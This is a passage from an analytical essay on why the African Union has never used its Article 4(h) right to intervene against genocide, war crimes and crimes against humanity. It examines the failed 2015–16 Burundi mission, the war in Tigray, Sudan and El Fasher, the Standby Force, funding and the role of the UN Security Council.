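Tanzania's foreign minister, Augustine Mahiga, argued that talks could still resolve the crisis. He pointed out that violence had eased since December and fewer refugees were leaving, and he warned that sending troops would cause panic and wreck the dialogue. He did not rule out a force that Burundi accepted, perhaps as part of a peace agreement. Uganda, whose president was leading the mediation, spoke only about the peace talks.

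Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, objected on principle. He said the crisis was an internal matter unless the elected government invited or consented to a deployment, and that Gambia would fight a forcible one "tooth and nail". Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who was presiding, thought it was too early to send troops while the situation was calming down, but said the AU could return to the idea if dialogue failed and things got worse.

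Most members said nothing. The Commission's draft had the PSC recommend that the Assembly approve the December measures, including the use of Article 4(h). Several delegations, including Chad and South Africa, wanted the references to military intervention removed. The attempt failed at this point because, without a PSC recommendation, the Assembly had no Article 4(h) proposal to vote on.

The PSC and the Commission spent another week negotiating over the text, which the AU released on 6 February. It recorded Burundi's rejection of the mission and the PSC's decision "not to deploy MAPROBU because it considers it premature" (African Union, 2016). The PSC did not find that Article 4(h) could never apply to Burundi, and it did not repeal the December authorisation, so the mission still formally existed.

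On 30 and 31 January the Assembly discussed Burundi in closed session, and this time Burundi's delegates could take part. Despite the PSC's decision, Smail Chergui, the AU's commissioner for peace and security, raised the mission again. In his draft, the Assembly appealed to Burundi to accept the mission and declared itself determined to take "the necessary action" if Burundi did not. The Burundians replied that they expected no armed force in Bujumbura, and they objected even to a delegation of presidents coming to discuss one.

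Obiang said he doubted that troops were needed without clear evidence of genocide or civil war. He applied the wrong threshold, as the AU had over Darfur, because Article 4(h) requires neither.

Chad's president, Idriss Déby, the Assembly's new chair, told the Burundians, "you are a sovereign country, but you cannot tell us that everything is ok". He insisted on sending the delegation but accepted that the AU could not force Burundi to take the troops. The Assembly agreed to send five heads of state or government, one from each region. It never voted on intervention, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Are African heads of state dropping the ball in Burundi?* (2016) confirms. The Government of Burundi (2016) afterwards welcomed the "wise decision" not to send troops without the request or consent of the Burundian people.

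### Asking for consent a second time

Burundi had ratified the Constitutive Act, like every other member. If ratification counts as consent to intervention, the AU needed only a vote of the Assembly in December 2015, but it still asked Burundi for consent.

Troops who arrive by agreement do not have to fight their way in, so even someone who firmly believed that ratification gave advance consent would ask first and keep Article 4(h) for a refusal. The PSC took this approach on 17 December, so its request for Burundi's consent does not show that the AU thought the ratification worthless.

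The AU's conduct after Burundi's refusal is harder to reconcile with advance consent. The PSC had reserved the clause for such a refusal, yet the Commission kept asking for consent. Chergui's draft referred to acting "for lack of explicit consent", which leaves room for the idea that Burundi had agreed in some other way, but he does not seem to have developed it. In Dersso's account of the two sessions, no delegation argues that Burundi consented when it ratified the Act. Ibrahima Fall, the AU's envoy to the region, told journalists during the summit that the Union had never intended to enter Burundi by force, and called the idea "unimaginable".

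The episode is weak evidence of what the law requires. Most governments kept silent, and silence in a closed meeting is a poor guide to legal opinion. Tanzania and Equatorial Guinea argued mainly that the facts did not justify force, which suggests that other facts might. Among the states whose statements Dersso reports, only Gambia clearly treated consent at the time as indispensable. The episode fits Erika de Wet's view that an intervention needs ad hoc consent as well as ratification, but it is better evidence of how AU governments behave than of what the treaty requires.

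### Fear of a precedent, or a badly prepared decision?

Wilén and Williams say the attempt failed mainly because Burundi's government conducted its diplomacy astutely and several African autocrats did not want a precedent for putting the protection of civilians above sovereignty.

Burundi's strongest leverage was its army. It had about 5,000 soldiers in the AU's mission in Somalia, and its government argued that a country that sent peacekeepers abroad did not need to receive them. The AU would have found it very awkward to invade a country whose troops it depended on. According to *The AU's Less Coercive Diplomacy on Burundi* (Williams, Global Observatory, 2016), each of these soldiers earned about $828 a month in allowances paid by the European Union, of which the Burundian government kept $200. The government's share for 5,000 soldiers comes to about $1 million a month. The PSC could have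 threatened to send the contingent home, but it apparently feared the effect of returning thousands of soldiers, without their extra pay, to a country in crisis.

Burundi also had sympathetic neighbours. The mediator, Yoweri Museveni, had led Uganda for 30 years and had removed its limit on presidential terms. Joseph Kabila was delaying elections in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But not every ruler who disliked term limits took Burundi's side. Paul Kagame had just changed Rwanda's constitution so that he could stay in office until 2034, yet his government kept calling on Nkurunziza to go.

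Crisis Group's *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016), based largely on interviews with officials and diplomats, found that Article 4(h) had "touched a nerve" among governments with poor records on democracy and human rights, which worried that the AU might one day use it on them. Jammeh had reason to worry, because less than a year after the summit he lost an election and refused to leave, and West African troops entered Gambia to make sure that the winner took office. The AU endorsed that operation, but it did not rely on Article 4(h).

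But presidents had the same reasons to fear a precedent in December, when their ambassadors approved the ultimatum. Dersso's account explains the change better. He objects to the common view that leaders simply put the security of regimes above that of people, and stresses how the AU made the two decisions. The Commission drove the December decision, and foreign ministries played little part. In January the ministries took charge, and the PSC considered Burundi afresh, with no procedure for presenting the ambassadors' reasoning to their superiors. No member state spoke up for the mission then, not even those Crisis Group names as strong supporters in December: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Algeria and, to a lesser extent, Uganda.

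Dersso also argues that the case for force had weakened. The AU's leaders could see that violence had fallen and mediation had restarted, and the Commission did not present convincing evidence of grave circumstances. He suspects that the threat of force helped calm the situation, which would have made intervention less likely.

By the summit, violence in Burundi had fallen from its December peak to about its level in the months before, when the PSC had chosen observers and sanctions. Williams reports 15 to 22 deaths a week from late December to mid-February. The conflict-monitoring project ACLED counted 668 deaths between April and 19 December, or roughly 18 a week without the 87 from the December attacks. Mahiga was right that the peak had passed, but the figures do not show that the crisis was ending. They are rough, and monitors often add deaths to such counts later.

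Williams thought that the situation at the end of January probably did not justify a forcible intervention on moral or prudential grounds, so it is difficult to attribute the outcome purely to self-interest. Fear of a precedent probably explains why so few governments wanted to save the proposal, while weak preparation explains how the PSC came to make a threat that its members' own leaders did not support. Only a case in which the killing had continued to rise could separate self-interest from doubt that intervention was justified. Obiang said that he would have reconsidered in that case, but his claim was never tested.

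### The Commission's part in it

Crisis Group praised the ultimatum in December, but by September 2016 it was much more critical, blaming the Commission and the ambassadors as well as the presidents.

The Commission writes most of the PSC's communiqués, often with little input from members. Ambassadors had 24 hours to clear the December text with their capitals, and one official told Crisis Group that only about a third had. Some delegations did not understand what invoking Article 4(h) would mean. The Commission did not check whether delegations had briefed their governments, and it gave no advance warning to the states and UN members whose help it would need. Dlamini-Zuma told the UN Secretary-General of the ultimatum before she told Nkurunziza.

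Crisis Group argues that the PSC left itself nothing further to threaten by going straight to Article 4(h). It had also misjudged Nkurunziza. Some in the Commission were convinced that he would grudgingly accept the mission, and his refusal shocked them. Dlamini-Zuma had tried to talk him out of a third term in March 2015 but made little effort in private after that. At the summit the Commission pressed on without building support among the members, partly because it was short of staff. The department responsible for the PSC and the AU's missions had filled only 26 of its 64 regular posts in 2015. Burundi's envoys had toured the continent saying that the post-election violence was mild and now under control.

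Wilén and Williams describe the ultimatum as coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to make a government act against its wishes. Such a threat is more credible if those making it are united, have carried out threats before and have the means to do so again. The AU met none of these conditions. Mahiga publicly criticised the ultimatum within days, and the AU had never used force against a member's recognised government.

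The AU also lacked the means to intervene. The troops were to come from the eastern brigade of the African Standby Force, which its planners had declared able to deploy within 14 days. A Western diplomat told Crisis Group that the brigade would need at least six months to set up a Burundi mission. The brigade could not use the battalion Burundi had pledged, and sending Rwandans, whom Burundi accused of arming its rebels, was politically impossible. Uganda and Kenya together already had more than 10,000 soldiers in Somalia. On 30 January the region's leaders approved the brigade's deployment "subject to consent" by Burundi. None of the plans covered landing troops against resistance.

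According to Crisis Group, the Commission had conceived the mission mainly as a threat to push Nkurunziza into talks, and he defied it. The threat may still have helped. Talks between the government and the opposition reopened in Entebbe on 28 December, eleven days after the ultimatum, and there were no killings on the scale of 11 December in the weeks that followed. Williams thinks it plausible that the threat deserves much of the credit. He also allows that both sides may merely have paused to see what outsiders would do, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

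### Burundi after the summit

The five leaders visited Bujumbura on 25 and 26 February 2016 and achieved little. South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, led the delegation, and his party had close ties to Nkurunziza's. He released his own statement, and the Commission then published a different one. The peace talks collapsed in July. The AU had authorised 200 human rights and military observers by the time of the visit, but only 42 had arrived by September, and the government restricted their movements.

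That month the UN Security Council authorised up to 228 police officers to monitor the situation, with Angola, China, Egypt and Venezuela abstaining. Burundi rejected them as well, and they never deployed. Wilén and Williams think the AU's retreat made this refusal easier. According to the African Union's *The 631st Meeting of the AU Peace and Security Council*, by October the PSC acknowledged that security had improved, particularly in the capital.

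Better evidence about the crimes came later. In September 2017 a UN commission of inquiry reported reasonable grounds to believe that Burundian state agents and members of the ruling party's youth wing had committed crimes against humanity since April 2015. That October, judges at the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation, two days before Burundi's withdrawal from the court took effect. At least one of the three grounds in Article 4(h) had therefore probably existed when the leaders met in January 2016. They did not have these findings at the time, but they had their own human rights commission's report of executions and did not ask for a legal assessment of it.

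Nkurunziza remained president until he died in June 2020, shortly before he was due to hand over to Évariste Ndayishimiye, his party's candidate, who had won that year's election. In February 2026 Ndayishimiye began a one-year term as chair of the African Union, which includes chairing its Assembly.

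## Sudan and other crises since 2016

The PSC has not threatened another member state with Article 4(h) since it backed down over Burundi. When West African governments threatened to send troops into Niger after the 2023 coup, they relied on the rules of their own bloc, ECOWAS. The crimes named in the clause have still been common in wars on the AU's agenda, including one in Ethiopia, where the AU has its headquarters.

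In November 2020 Ethiopia's federal government sent its army against the party that ran Tigray, the country's northernmost region. Eritrean troops fought on the government's side. Over the next two years hundreds of thousands of people may have died, many of them from hunger and lack of medical care.

Ethiopia was a member of the PSC when the war in Tigray began. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called the campaign a law-enforcement operation. The AU's chair sent three former presidents as envoys, but Abiy would not let them mediate with Tigray's leaders. The PSC did not hold a meeting devoted to the war until November 2021, a year after the fighting started, when it asked for a ceasefire and talks. By then the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had opened an inquiry, which Ethiopia said had no legal basis. In September 2022 UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe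 that the government and its allies had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that Tigrayan forces had committed war crimes.

AU mediators led by Olusegun Obasanjo brokered an agreement in Pretoria in November 2022 that ended most of the fighting in Tigray. Mediation achieved more there than it had in Darfur, though only after two years of atrocities. Intervention was never a realistic alternative, because the Assembly would have had to order an invasion of Ethiopia, where it usually meets and which has one of the largest armies in Africa.

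### The war in Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur, went to war with each other on 15 April 2023. Their commanders, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo of the RSF, had ruled together after a coup in October 2021. They fell out over plans to merge the RSF into the army.

The UN estimates that tens of thousands of people have died in Sudan and around 13 million have been displaced (Abdelrheem and Abushamala, 2026, *Sudanese dialogue to begin 'soon' to pave way for comprehensive reconciliation, elections*). *Sudan's Crisis is Africa's Crisis And Its Responsibility*, a January 2026 Amani Africa policy brief by former AU officials Said Djinnit and El-Ghassim Wane, gives a figure of more than 150,000 deaths, including those from causes related to the violence. About two-thirds of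 the population needs humanitarian aid.

Both sides have committed crimes listed in Article 4(h). A UN fact-finding mission concluded in the UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2025) that most of the violations by the army and the RSF amounted to war crimes, and that the RSF's conduct might also constitute crimes against humanity.

The worst episode came a month after that report, in El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur. The RSF had besieged the city for about 18 months and surrounded it with more than 31 kilometres of earth walls to control who could leave. Food ran so short that people ate animal fodder. In April 2025 RSF fighters had killed more than 1,000 people at Zamzam, a nearby camp for the displaced. They took the city on 26 and 27 October. DW reported that an armed group allied with the army said the RSF killed more than 2,000 unarmed people in those two days, though that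 figure comes from one side in the war.

The same UN mission then investigated El Fasher separately and published its findings in the UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026). Over the course of its work it had interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area, and it verified 25 videos. Neither Sudan's government nor the RSF replied to its requests. It found that the RSF had committed three of the acts that can constitute genocide against the Zaghawa and the Fur, two non-Arab peoples of Darfur:

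- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group

The mission inferred the intent to destroy these groups from the scale and pattern of the attacks and from what the attackers said. Survivors had heard fighters announce that they would kill every Zaghawa they found, and the fighters spared women they took for Arabs. The investigators concluded that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference". They also found crimes against humanity, including extermination and persecution, and many war crimes.

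Elsewhere the report is more cautious. Its summary describes "indicators of a genocidal path", and its conclusions refer to indications "pointing to genocide". The mission is not a court, and a judge could read the evidence of intent differently. But Article 4(h) requires only one of its three crimes, and the evidence for the other two is very strong. In 2004 the AU's leaders could at least argue about whether Darfur had reached the threshold, but it is difficult to see how they could do so now.

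### What the PSC decided

The PSC had warnings about El Fasher long before the city fell. In May 2024 it asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to investigate reported atrocities there, and a month later it proposed an extraordinary summit on Sudan, according to Amnesty International's *All eyes on proposed AU probe in Sudan* (2024). The investigators worked remotely. In July 2025, more than a year into the siege, they reported indiscriminate attacks, extrajudicial killings and ethnically motivated violence.

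On 27 October 2025 Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the AU Commission, condemned "alleged war crimes" in El Fasher (African Union, 2025). The PSC held an emergency meeting the next day. In its *Communiqué* (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2025), it condemned the RSF for grave violations of human rights and humanitarian law but, unlike Youssouf, did not call them war crimes. It also called for a special summit, sixteen months after first proposing one.

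The communiqué cites Article 7 of the PSC Protocol as its legal basis. That article includes the power to recommend intervention, but it also includes the PSC's powers to send peacekeepers and impose sanctions, and the PSC routinely cites the whole article when it meets. The citation is too general to count as invoking Article 4(h).

The PSC returned to Sudan on 16 December, when it adopted the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique of the 1319th Meeting of the PSC* (2025), and its members' ministers met on 12 February 2026 and adopted the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026). None of the three texts mentions Article 4(h). The most practical request of October, for a plan to protect civilians, had disappeared by February:

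| Meeting | Plan to protect civilians | Report on the war's foreign backers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Due in three weeks | Due in three weeks |
| 16 December 2025 | Requested again, with no deadline | Requested again, with no deadline |
| 12 February 2026 | Not requested | Due in three months |

The heads of state met in Addis Ababa two days after the ministers and did not authorise an intervention.

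On 16 and 17 August 2026 a PSC delegation visited Khartoum, which the army had recaptured. The delegation's leader, Mohamed Khaled of Algeria, stressed that the PSC respected states' sovereignty and rejected interference in their internal affairs, according to Sudan's state news agency, quoted by Abdelrheem and Abushamala. However, AU sources in Sudan Tribune's *AU visit to Sudan did not discuss lifting suspension, sources say* (2026) said the delegation told Burhan that his government came from an unconstitutional takeover. Both accounts could be accurate, since each side had reason to publicise the part that suited it. If Khaled meant that non-interference binds the AU, he overlooked that Article 4(g) binds the member states and not the Union.

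That October, drone strikes in Sudan and the disputed area of Abyei reportedly killed more than 250 people within a few days, and Youssouf responded by calling for a humanitarian ceasefire and respect for Sudan's sovereignty, according to Pan-African News Wire's *African Union Condemns Deadly Drone Strikes in Sudan, Abyei* (2026). On 6 November the PSC and its European Union counterpart jointly demanded an end to the fighting. Later that month Ethiopia offered to host peace talks. Europa Press' *La UA destaca la "importancia" de la propuesta de Etiopía* (2026) reports that the RSF's political alliance accepted, but Sudan's government refused because it accuses Ethiopia of backing the RSF. Youssouf took note of both positions and reaffirmed his support for mediation by the Assembly's chair, Burundi's President Ndayishimiye. The coverage of these statements mentions no step towards Article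 4(h).

### Calls to use the clause, and the replies

Djinnit and Wane advocate using Article 4(h) in Sudan. Djinnit was the AU's commissioner for peace and security during the Darfur crisis, and Wane later directed the department that handled such crises. They propose that the PSC formally determine whether the crimes in Sudan have reached the article's threshold. They admit that the AU could not send a force to act on the finding and is unlikely to be able to soon, but argue that the finding would still strengthen the AU's diplomacy and show the war's foreign backers that Africa considers the situation unacceptable.

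Chatham House's *The AU summit is an opportunity for decisive action* (2026), published the day before the February summit, called on the heads of state themselves to invoke Article 4(h), similarly arguing that this would raise the political cost of the war for both sides and their sponsors.

A finding that carries no threat would be a more modest use of Article 4(h) than the Burundi ultimatum. It could not fail as the ultimatum did, because there would be no threat for the RSF to defy, but it might have little effect for the same reason. UN investigators have already described the crimes in detail, and their reports have not stopped the war. An AU finding would add something mainly if it embarrassed African governments that help one side, and those governments would have some say in whether the AU made it.

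Djinnit and Wane also want the AU to explore a protection mission, but they would first consult the government, the RSF and the civilian opposition about what each would accept. *Protecting Civilians In Sudan*, a paper by Andemariam, Khair and Delbaere for the campaign group Avaaz, calls for a civilian protection force and lists the lack of state consent among the "excuses for inaction" to overcome. It addresses this call to a coalition of Britain, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway, which could not rely on Article 4(h) because the right to intervene under it belongs to the Union. Without Sudan's agreement or a Security Council mandate, their force would be the kind of unilateral intervention that Kevin Jon Heller distinguished from action under the clause.

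A Security Council mandate would be hard to get. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution that called for a ceasefire and better protection of civilians, even though the text did not authorise a force. Britain and Sierra Leone had drafted the resolution, and the other fourteen members voted for it.

The PSC usually responds to demands for stronger action by saying that the war has no military solution, a phrase that appears in all three communiqués. It may well be right that neither the army nor the RSF can win, but that is not a reason against protecting civilians, since a force could guard a town or an aid route without settling the war. In practice, though, protecting civilians would be hard to separate from the wider war. To save El Fasher, an AU force would have had to break a siege by the RSF, which had drones and heavy artillery.

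Sudan's government replies that the country's affairs belong to the Sudanese. Its prime minister, Kamil Idris, told the delegation in August that foreign interference was a "red line", as was treating the army and the RSF as equals. Sovereignty is a principle of the Constitutive Act, but Sudan accepted Article 4(h) in the same treaty.

The most convincing reply is that the AU lacks troops. It already struggles to pay for its mission in Somalia, and in November the PSC and its EU counterpart warned that money problems could undermine that mission, according to Radio Generation's *Sudan, DRC and Sahel crises top AU-EU security meeting in Addis Ababa* (2026). Several neighbours with sizeable armies are also compromised. Chatham House reports that many Sudanese civilians see Egypt as aligned with the army and Uganda as leaning towards the RSF, and Ethiopia faces the accusation that wrecked its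 offer of talks. A force without these countries would be short of soldiers and nearby bases, but if they took part, one side or the other would treat it as an enemy.

### A suspended member's consent

The AU suspended Sudan after the October 2021 coup and has kept the suspension in place. Pan-African News Wire's *African Peace and Security Council Declines to Lift Sudan's AU Suspension* (2026) reports that the PSC declined a proposal to lift it at the ministers' meeting in February 2026, although Egypt, which chaired the meeting, and Algeria were working to end it. Sudan therefore cannot vote in the Assembly, even on an intervention in its own territory. Under the stricter way of counting the two-thirds majority, its absence would still have the effect of a vote against.

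Suspension does not cancel Sudan's advance consent, if ratification amounted to consent in the first place. Sudan is still a member and has not used the procedure for leaving the Union. Article 25 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, the treaty under which the AU suspends governments after coups, requires a suspended state to keep fulfilling its obligations to the Union. Without this rule, officers could escape Article 4(h) by overthrowing their government.

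Part of the case for treating ratification as consent is that a state gave the decision to a body in which it has a voice. Sudan is suspended and no longer has that voice, and the civilians whom the coup removed lost it along with the generals. It is therefore fair to object that an intervention now looks less like something Sudan agreed to. This objection is hard to turn into a legal argument, though, because the Act itself provides for suspension and Sudan accepted that provision too.

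The harder problem is whether Burhan can withdraw Sudan's consent. If the target government's objection defeats an intervention, it matters whether his government may speak for the country. The AU has given mixed signals on this. It excludes his government from its meetings because of the coup, yet in February the PSC called it the "Transitional Government of Sudan" and welcomed its return to Khartoum. Chatham House criticised the use of that name as legitimising one side in the war.

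The AU can suspend a state without refusing to recognise its government, and Burhan's officials still represent Sudan at the United Nations, so his objection would probably count as Sudan's. The AU could have argued that a government born of a coup has no authority to revoke an earlier government's consent, but it weakens that argument each time it treats Burhan's ministers as the country's government.

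### Crimes by a paramilitary force

The RSF's atrocities fall under Article 4(h) even though it is not the government. It was part of the state's forces under a 2017 law until Burhan ordered its dissolution in September 2023. Most of the legal debate about advance consent, however, concerns governments that massacre their people and refuse outside help. In Darfur, the RSF committed the worst crimes and controls the territory, while the government that could legally agree or object to intervention has lost it.

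If ad hoc consent is required, an AU mission to protect civilians there would need the government's agreement, but that agreement would not get convoys into El Fasher. The RSF could let the mission in, but its permission would have no legal value for the AU, which has told its members not to recognise the RSF's parallel government.

Burhan's government could solve the legal problem by asking for African troops under Article 4(j). It has instead asked the AU to support listing the RSF as a terrorist organisation, and Idris says the army will retake Darfur itself. Troops who came at the army's request to fight the RSF would be siding with a force that UN investigators also accuse of war crimes. A mission that protected civilians from both sides would be fairer, but Burhan would have much less reason to invite it. Such a mission is the one kind of operation in Sudan for which the AU would clearly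 need Article 4(h), and its soldiers might have to fight both the army and the RSF.

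## Why the right has never been exercised

Since 2004 at least seven crises in AU member states have produced credible evidence of the crimes in Article 4(h), and the Assembly has not authorised intervention in any of them. There are several rival explanations:

- Presidents who could be the next target do not want to set a precedent.
- The two-thirds rule in the Assembly lets a minority of governments block a proposal.
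- The AU lacks troops and money.
- Governments doubt that they may act without the UN Security Council.
- No independent body decides whether the crimes have occurred, so governments can dispute it.
- Troops who come with the host's agreement are an easier substitute.
- The threat of intervention does some of the work, so the lack of an actual intervention is not a failure.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but the obstacles they describe would arise at different stages. Someone has to propose an intervention before the PSC can recommend it, the Assembly can approve it and states can send troops. In six of the seven crises, the PSC never proposed using Article 4(h). Over Burundi, it threatened to recommend intervention but did not. Later obstacles, such as a vote in the Assembly, could have mattered only if officials expected them and gave up.

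In the table, "yes" means there is direct evidence that the reason influenced the outcome. "Perhaps" means the reason fits events but there is no direct evidence for it. "No" means events count against it, and a dash means the process stopped before the reason could matter.

| Crisis | Fear of precedent | Two-thirds vote | Troops and money | Security Council | Disputed threshold | Invited troops instead | Effect of a threat |
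|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2004–07 | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | – | Yes, in 2004 | Yes | No threat |
| Libya, 2011 | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | No threat |
| Central African Republic, 2013–14 | – | – | – | No | – | Yes | No threat |
| South Sudan, 2013–15 | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | – | No | Yes | No threat |
| Burundi, 2015–16 | Yes | – | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps |
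| Tigray, 2020–22 | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | No | No threat |
| Sudan since 2023 | Perhaps | – | Perhaps | – | No | No | No threat |

All the reasons supported by direct evidence took effect before anyone had to find troops or win a vote. They led governments to choose something other than force or to deny that force was justified.

### Presidents who could be next

If presidents are protecting themselves, we would expect the AU to respond more firmly to threats against governments than to crimes by governments. Its record on coups fits this. Crisis Group points out that the ban on unconstitutional changes of government is the only founding principle with a specific penalty, which is suspension. Yet when the presidents of Rwanda and Congo-Brazzaville changed their constitutions in 2015, the AU Commission did not condemn them. Comparative studies of how the AU applies these rules,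 reviewed in *Public attitudes toward external democracy promotion in Africa* (2023), also found that coups receive more attention than other threats to democracy.

Those studies disagree about why the AU is inconsistent. Some blame its weak capacity and others its poor coordination with regional blocs. Another explanation is that organisations respond more reliably when their treaties specify what to do. Suspension also takes few resources, the PSC can impose it alone, and a coup is hard to deny. An invasion has none of these advantages, so the contrast with coups does not prove that presidents are protecting themselves.

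Even when no troops were needed, the AU has mostly avoided measures against sitting governments. The PSC could have declared that crimes against humanity were taking place in Darfur or South Sudan, but did not, and its sanctions over Burundi never took effect. The burden of sending troops cannot explain this restraint, but deference to governments in office can. In South Sudan, however, the PSC's stated worry was that a declaration might upset peace talks.

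Some evidence counts against the idea that leaders avoid intervention for fear of becoming targets themselves. Nigeria was among the strongest supporters of the ultimatum to Burundi, while its own army faced accusations of war crimes in the fight against Boko Haram. In October 2025 the PSC did not call the RSF's killings in El Fasher war crimes, although condemning a paramilitary force in those terms would not have endangered any president. The PSC's hopes for mediation, or some members' ties to the war's sponsors, would explain its caution better.

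The PSC's membership since April 2026 would make a recommendation difficult. *Repositioning the AU PSC*, from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, lists the fifteen members who will serve until March 2028. Five of them, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Somalia, have had recent wars at home in which one side or another was accused of war crimes. With one ally, these five could defeat any recommendation, though Nigeria's conduct in 2015 is a reason not to assume they would try.

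### The two-thirds rule

If a minority of governments were blocking intervention, there should be evidence of it, such as proposals that failed despite majority support or sponsors who withdrew them after counting their supporters. The Assembly has failed to reach a two-thirds majority on other matters. In July 2016, for example, no candidate to succeed Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma as head of the AU Commission won enough votes, and she had to stay on. Crisis Group attributes this to dissatisfaction with the candidates.

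Nothing similar has happened with Article 4(h), because the Assembly has never voted on it. Commission officials do not seem to have counted supporters over Burundi either. Some did not know they had to build a consensus, according to Crisis Group, and others assumed the leaders would accept a smaller force. A simple majority rule would not have saved the proposal, since no government spoke up for it at the summit.

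The rule might still discourage proposals, because an ambassador who knows that 19 governments can defeat one has less reason to spend months on it. This is plausible, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest.

### The Standby Force

The AU has announced several times that its African Standby Force was nearly ready. After it missed the 2010 target, it set a new one for 2015. In December 2013, a panel of experts appointed by the AU reported that the force would probably miss that date too without a major effort. The panel also found that the AU had missed its 2012 target for testing the force's rapid-deployment units, which are meant to reach a genocide within 14 days.

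The AU declared the force fully operational in 2016. *External Funding Dependence in African Union Conflict Resolution*, an opinion article in E-International Relations, puts the force's cost at more than $1 billion over fourteen years and says that it still could not deploy rapidly, which was its main purpose. The article suggests that the AU made the declaration early to satisfy the donors who had paid. This is a guess about motives, but the AU's later decisions support the claim that the force was not ready.

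One unresolved problem was command. The brigades belong to regional blocs and their soldiers to individual states, so the AU needed an agreement on who could order them to move. It took eight years to get one:

- **2018:** work on the agreement began, according to ISS's *Can a new agreement fix the African Standby Force coordination gap*.
- **2022:** the PSC called for a rethink of the whole force, and a strategic review followed.
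- **January 2025:** the PSC examined the force's readiness. It did not return to the subject for more than fifteen months, as Amani Africa's *Update on the Operationalisation of the African Standby Force (ASF)* (2026) records.
- **February 2026:** the Assembly told the Commission to speed up the signing, a decision that the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1346th meeting of the PSC* (2026) recalls.
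- **May 2026:** the PSC asked for a dashboard of critical gaps by July. Amani Africa's *May Monthly Digest 2026* (2026) called full readiness an "elusive pursuit".
- **October 2026:** news outlets reported that the AU and the blocs had signed the agreement at El Alamein in Egypt.

The agreement defines who does what and who commands at each stage, from preparation and logistics to withdrawal. allAfrica's *Ecowas, AU, Regional Blocs Sign Pact On African Standby Force Deployment* lists the West, Central, North and Southern African bodies among those that endorsed the agreement, but no East African one, though the list may be incomplete. The AU had counted on the eastern brigade for Burundi.

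Settling the chain of command does not oblige a state to send soldiers against a government that will fight them. El Balad's *مذكرة تفاهم لتعزيز قوة التدخل الأفريقية وتطوير منظومة السلم والأمن بالقارة*, an Egyptian news report, quotes the UN's envoy to the AU, Parfait Onanga-Anyanga, as saying that the force depends on members' continuing political commitment, including supplying soldiers, police and civilians when a crisis breaks out. The PSC's attention has moved towards problems on which governments welcome help. In May 2026 it cited terrorism and the spread of drones as reasons to keep revising its tools, according to allAfrica's *1346eme réunion du CPS tenue le 15 mai 2026* (2026).

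African armies deploy abroad when their governments want them to. E-International Relations lists regional missions to Gambia, Lesotho, Mozambique and eastern Congo, all outside the AU's Standby Force procedures. Someone with a claim to speak for the host state had agreed to each mission, and none had to defeat the host's army. These missions show that the AU could probably have found troops for a small operation against weak resistance, but not that it could have fought Sudan or Ethiopia.

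Readiness does not appear to be the main constraint, because the AU did not become bolder as it declared more of the force ready. It made its only threat under Article 4(h) in December 2015, and has made none since declaring the whole force operational. A lack of troops is reason enough not to invade Ethiopia, and nearly enough for Sudan, but it does not explain why the PSC avoided steps that needed no troops.

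### Who pays

The AU depended heavily on outside money at the time of the Burundi crisis. Crisis Group reports that member states were to provide about $170 million of the AU's estimated $417 million budget for 2016, which excluded peace operations, and foreign partners were to provide the rest. Donors were expected to fund 92 per cent of the AU's programmes. At the end of 2015 members had paid 68 per cent of what they owed, and only nineteen had paid in full. In July 2015 AU leaders promised to cover a quarter of the cost of peace operations, and a year later they adopted a scheme that was supposed to raise $400 million a year. These figures are about ten years old, and the AU has since revived its Peace Fund.

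E-International Relations argues that this dependence lets donors decide where and how the AU deals with conflict. Donors may have shaped the missions that the AU did send, but they did not prevent it from invoking Article 4(h) over Burundi or Darfur. Several Western governments wanted stronger action in Burundi than African leaders did. The United States at first backed the largest of three options for a UN police force, with 3,000 officers, and the idea of an armed international presence came from Western members of the Security Council. In 2004 the United States was also pressing the AU over Darfur.

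The Security Council tried to ease the funding problem in December 2023, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2719. Until then the UN had supported AU missions through special arrangements. In Somalia, for example, it supplied logistics while the European Union paid soldiers' allowances. The resolution allows the UN to pay up to 75 per cent of an AU-led operation's annual budget from its members' mandatory contributions. The AU and the UN must jointly raise the rest. The Council must authorise each operation separately.

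If the Assembly sent troops under Article 4(h) without a Security Council mandate, they would get no money under Resolution 2719. Even governments that think ratification alone makes an intervention lawful would need the Council's approval to get UN funding. The resolution therefore makes well-funded operations more likely only where the Council agrees, and it gives governments another reason not to act without it.

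Authorisation does not guarantee the money either. The AU's mission in Somalia was the first candidate for funding under the resolution. In December 2024 the Council authorised a new phase of the mission but postponed the decision on funding until the following May. It then took no decision, because the United States opposed using the resolution for Somalia. Onanga-Anyanga said in October 2026 that the Standby Force agreement could help clarify how to carry out the resolution, so some procedures were still unsettled almost three years after the resolution was adopted.

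### The Security Council as an obstacle

Governments held back by legal doubt would ask the Security Council for a mandate, or at least cite the lack of one, and would be more willing to act once it approved. The PSC did ask for a resolution in December 2015, but the Security Council only "took note with interest" of the PSC's communiqué. An AU official later told Crisis Group that the Commission saw the Security Council as the obstacle to deployment.

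The AU had made it hard for the Council to approve its request. The Commission had no detailed plan and no promises of troops when it asked. African members of the Council were also divided. In November 2015 Angola had advised against using wording taken directly from the PSC's statements. Russia and China supported Angola until the Commission persuaded them to withdraw their objections. Crisis Group says both tend to follow African members on African crises. A veto was possible, but a united African position would have made one less likely.

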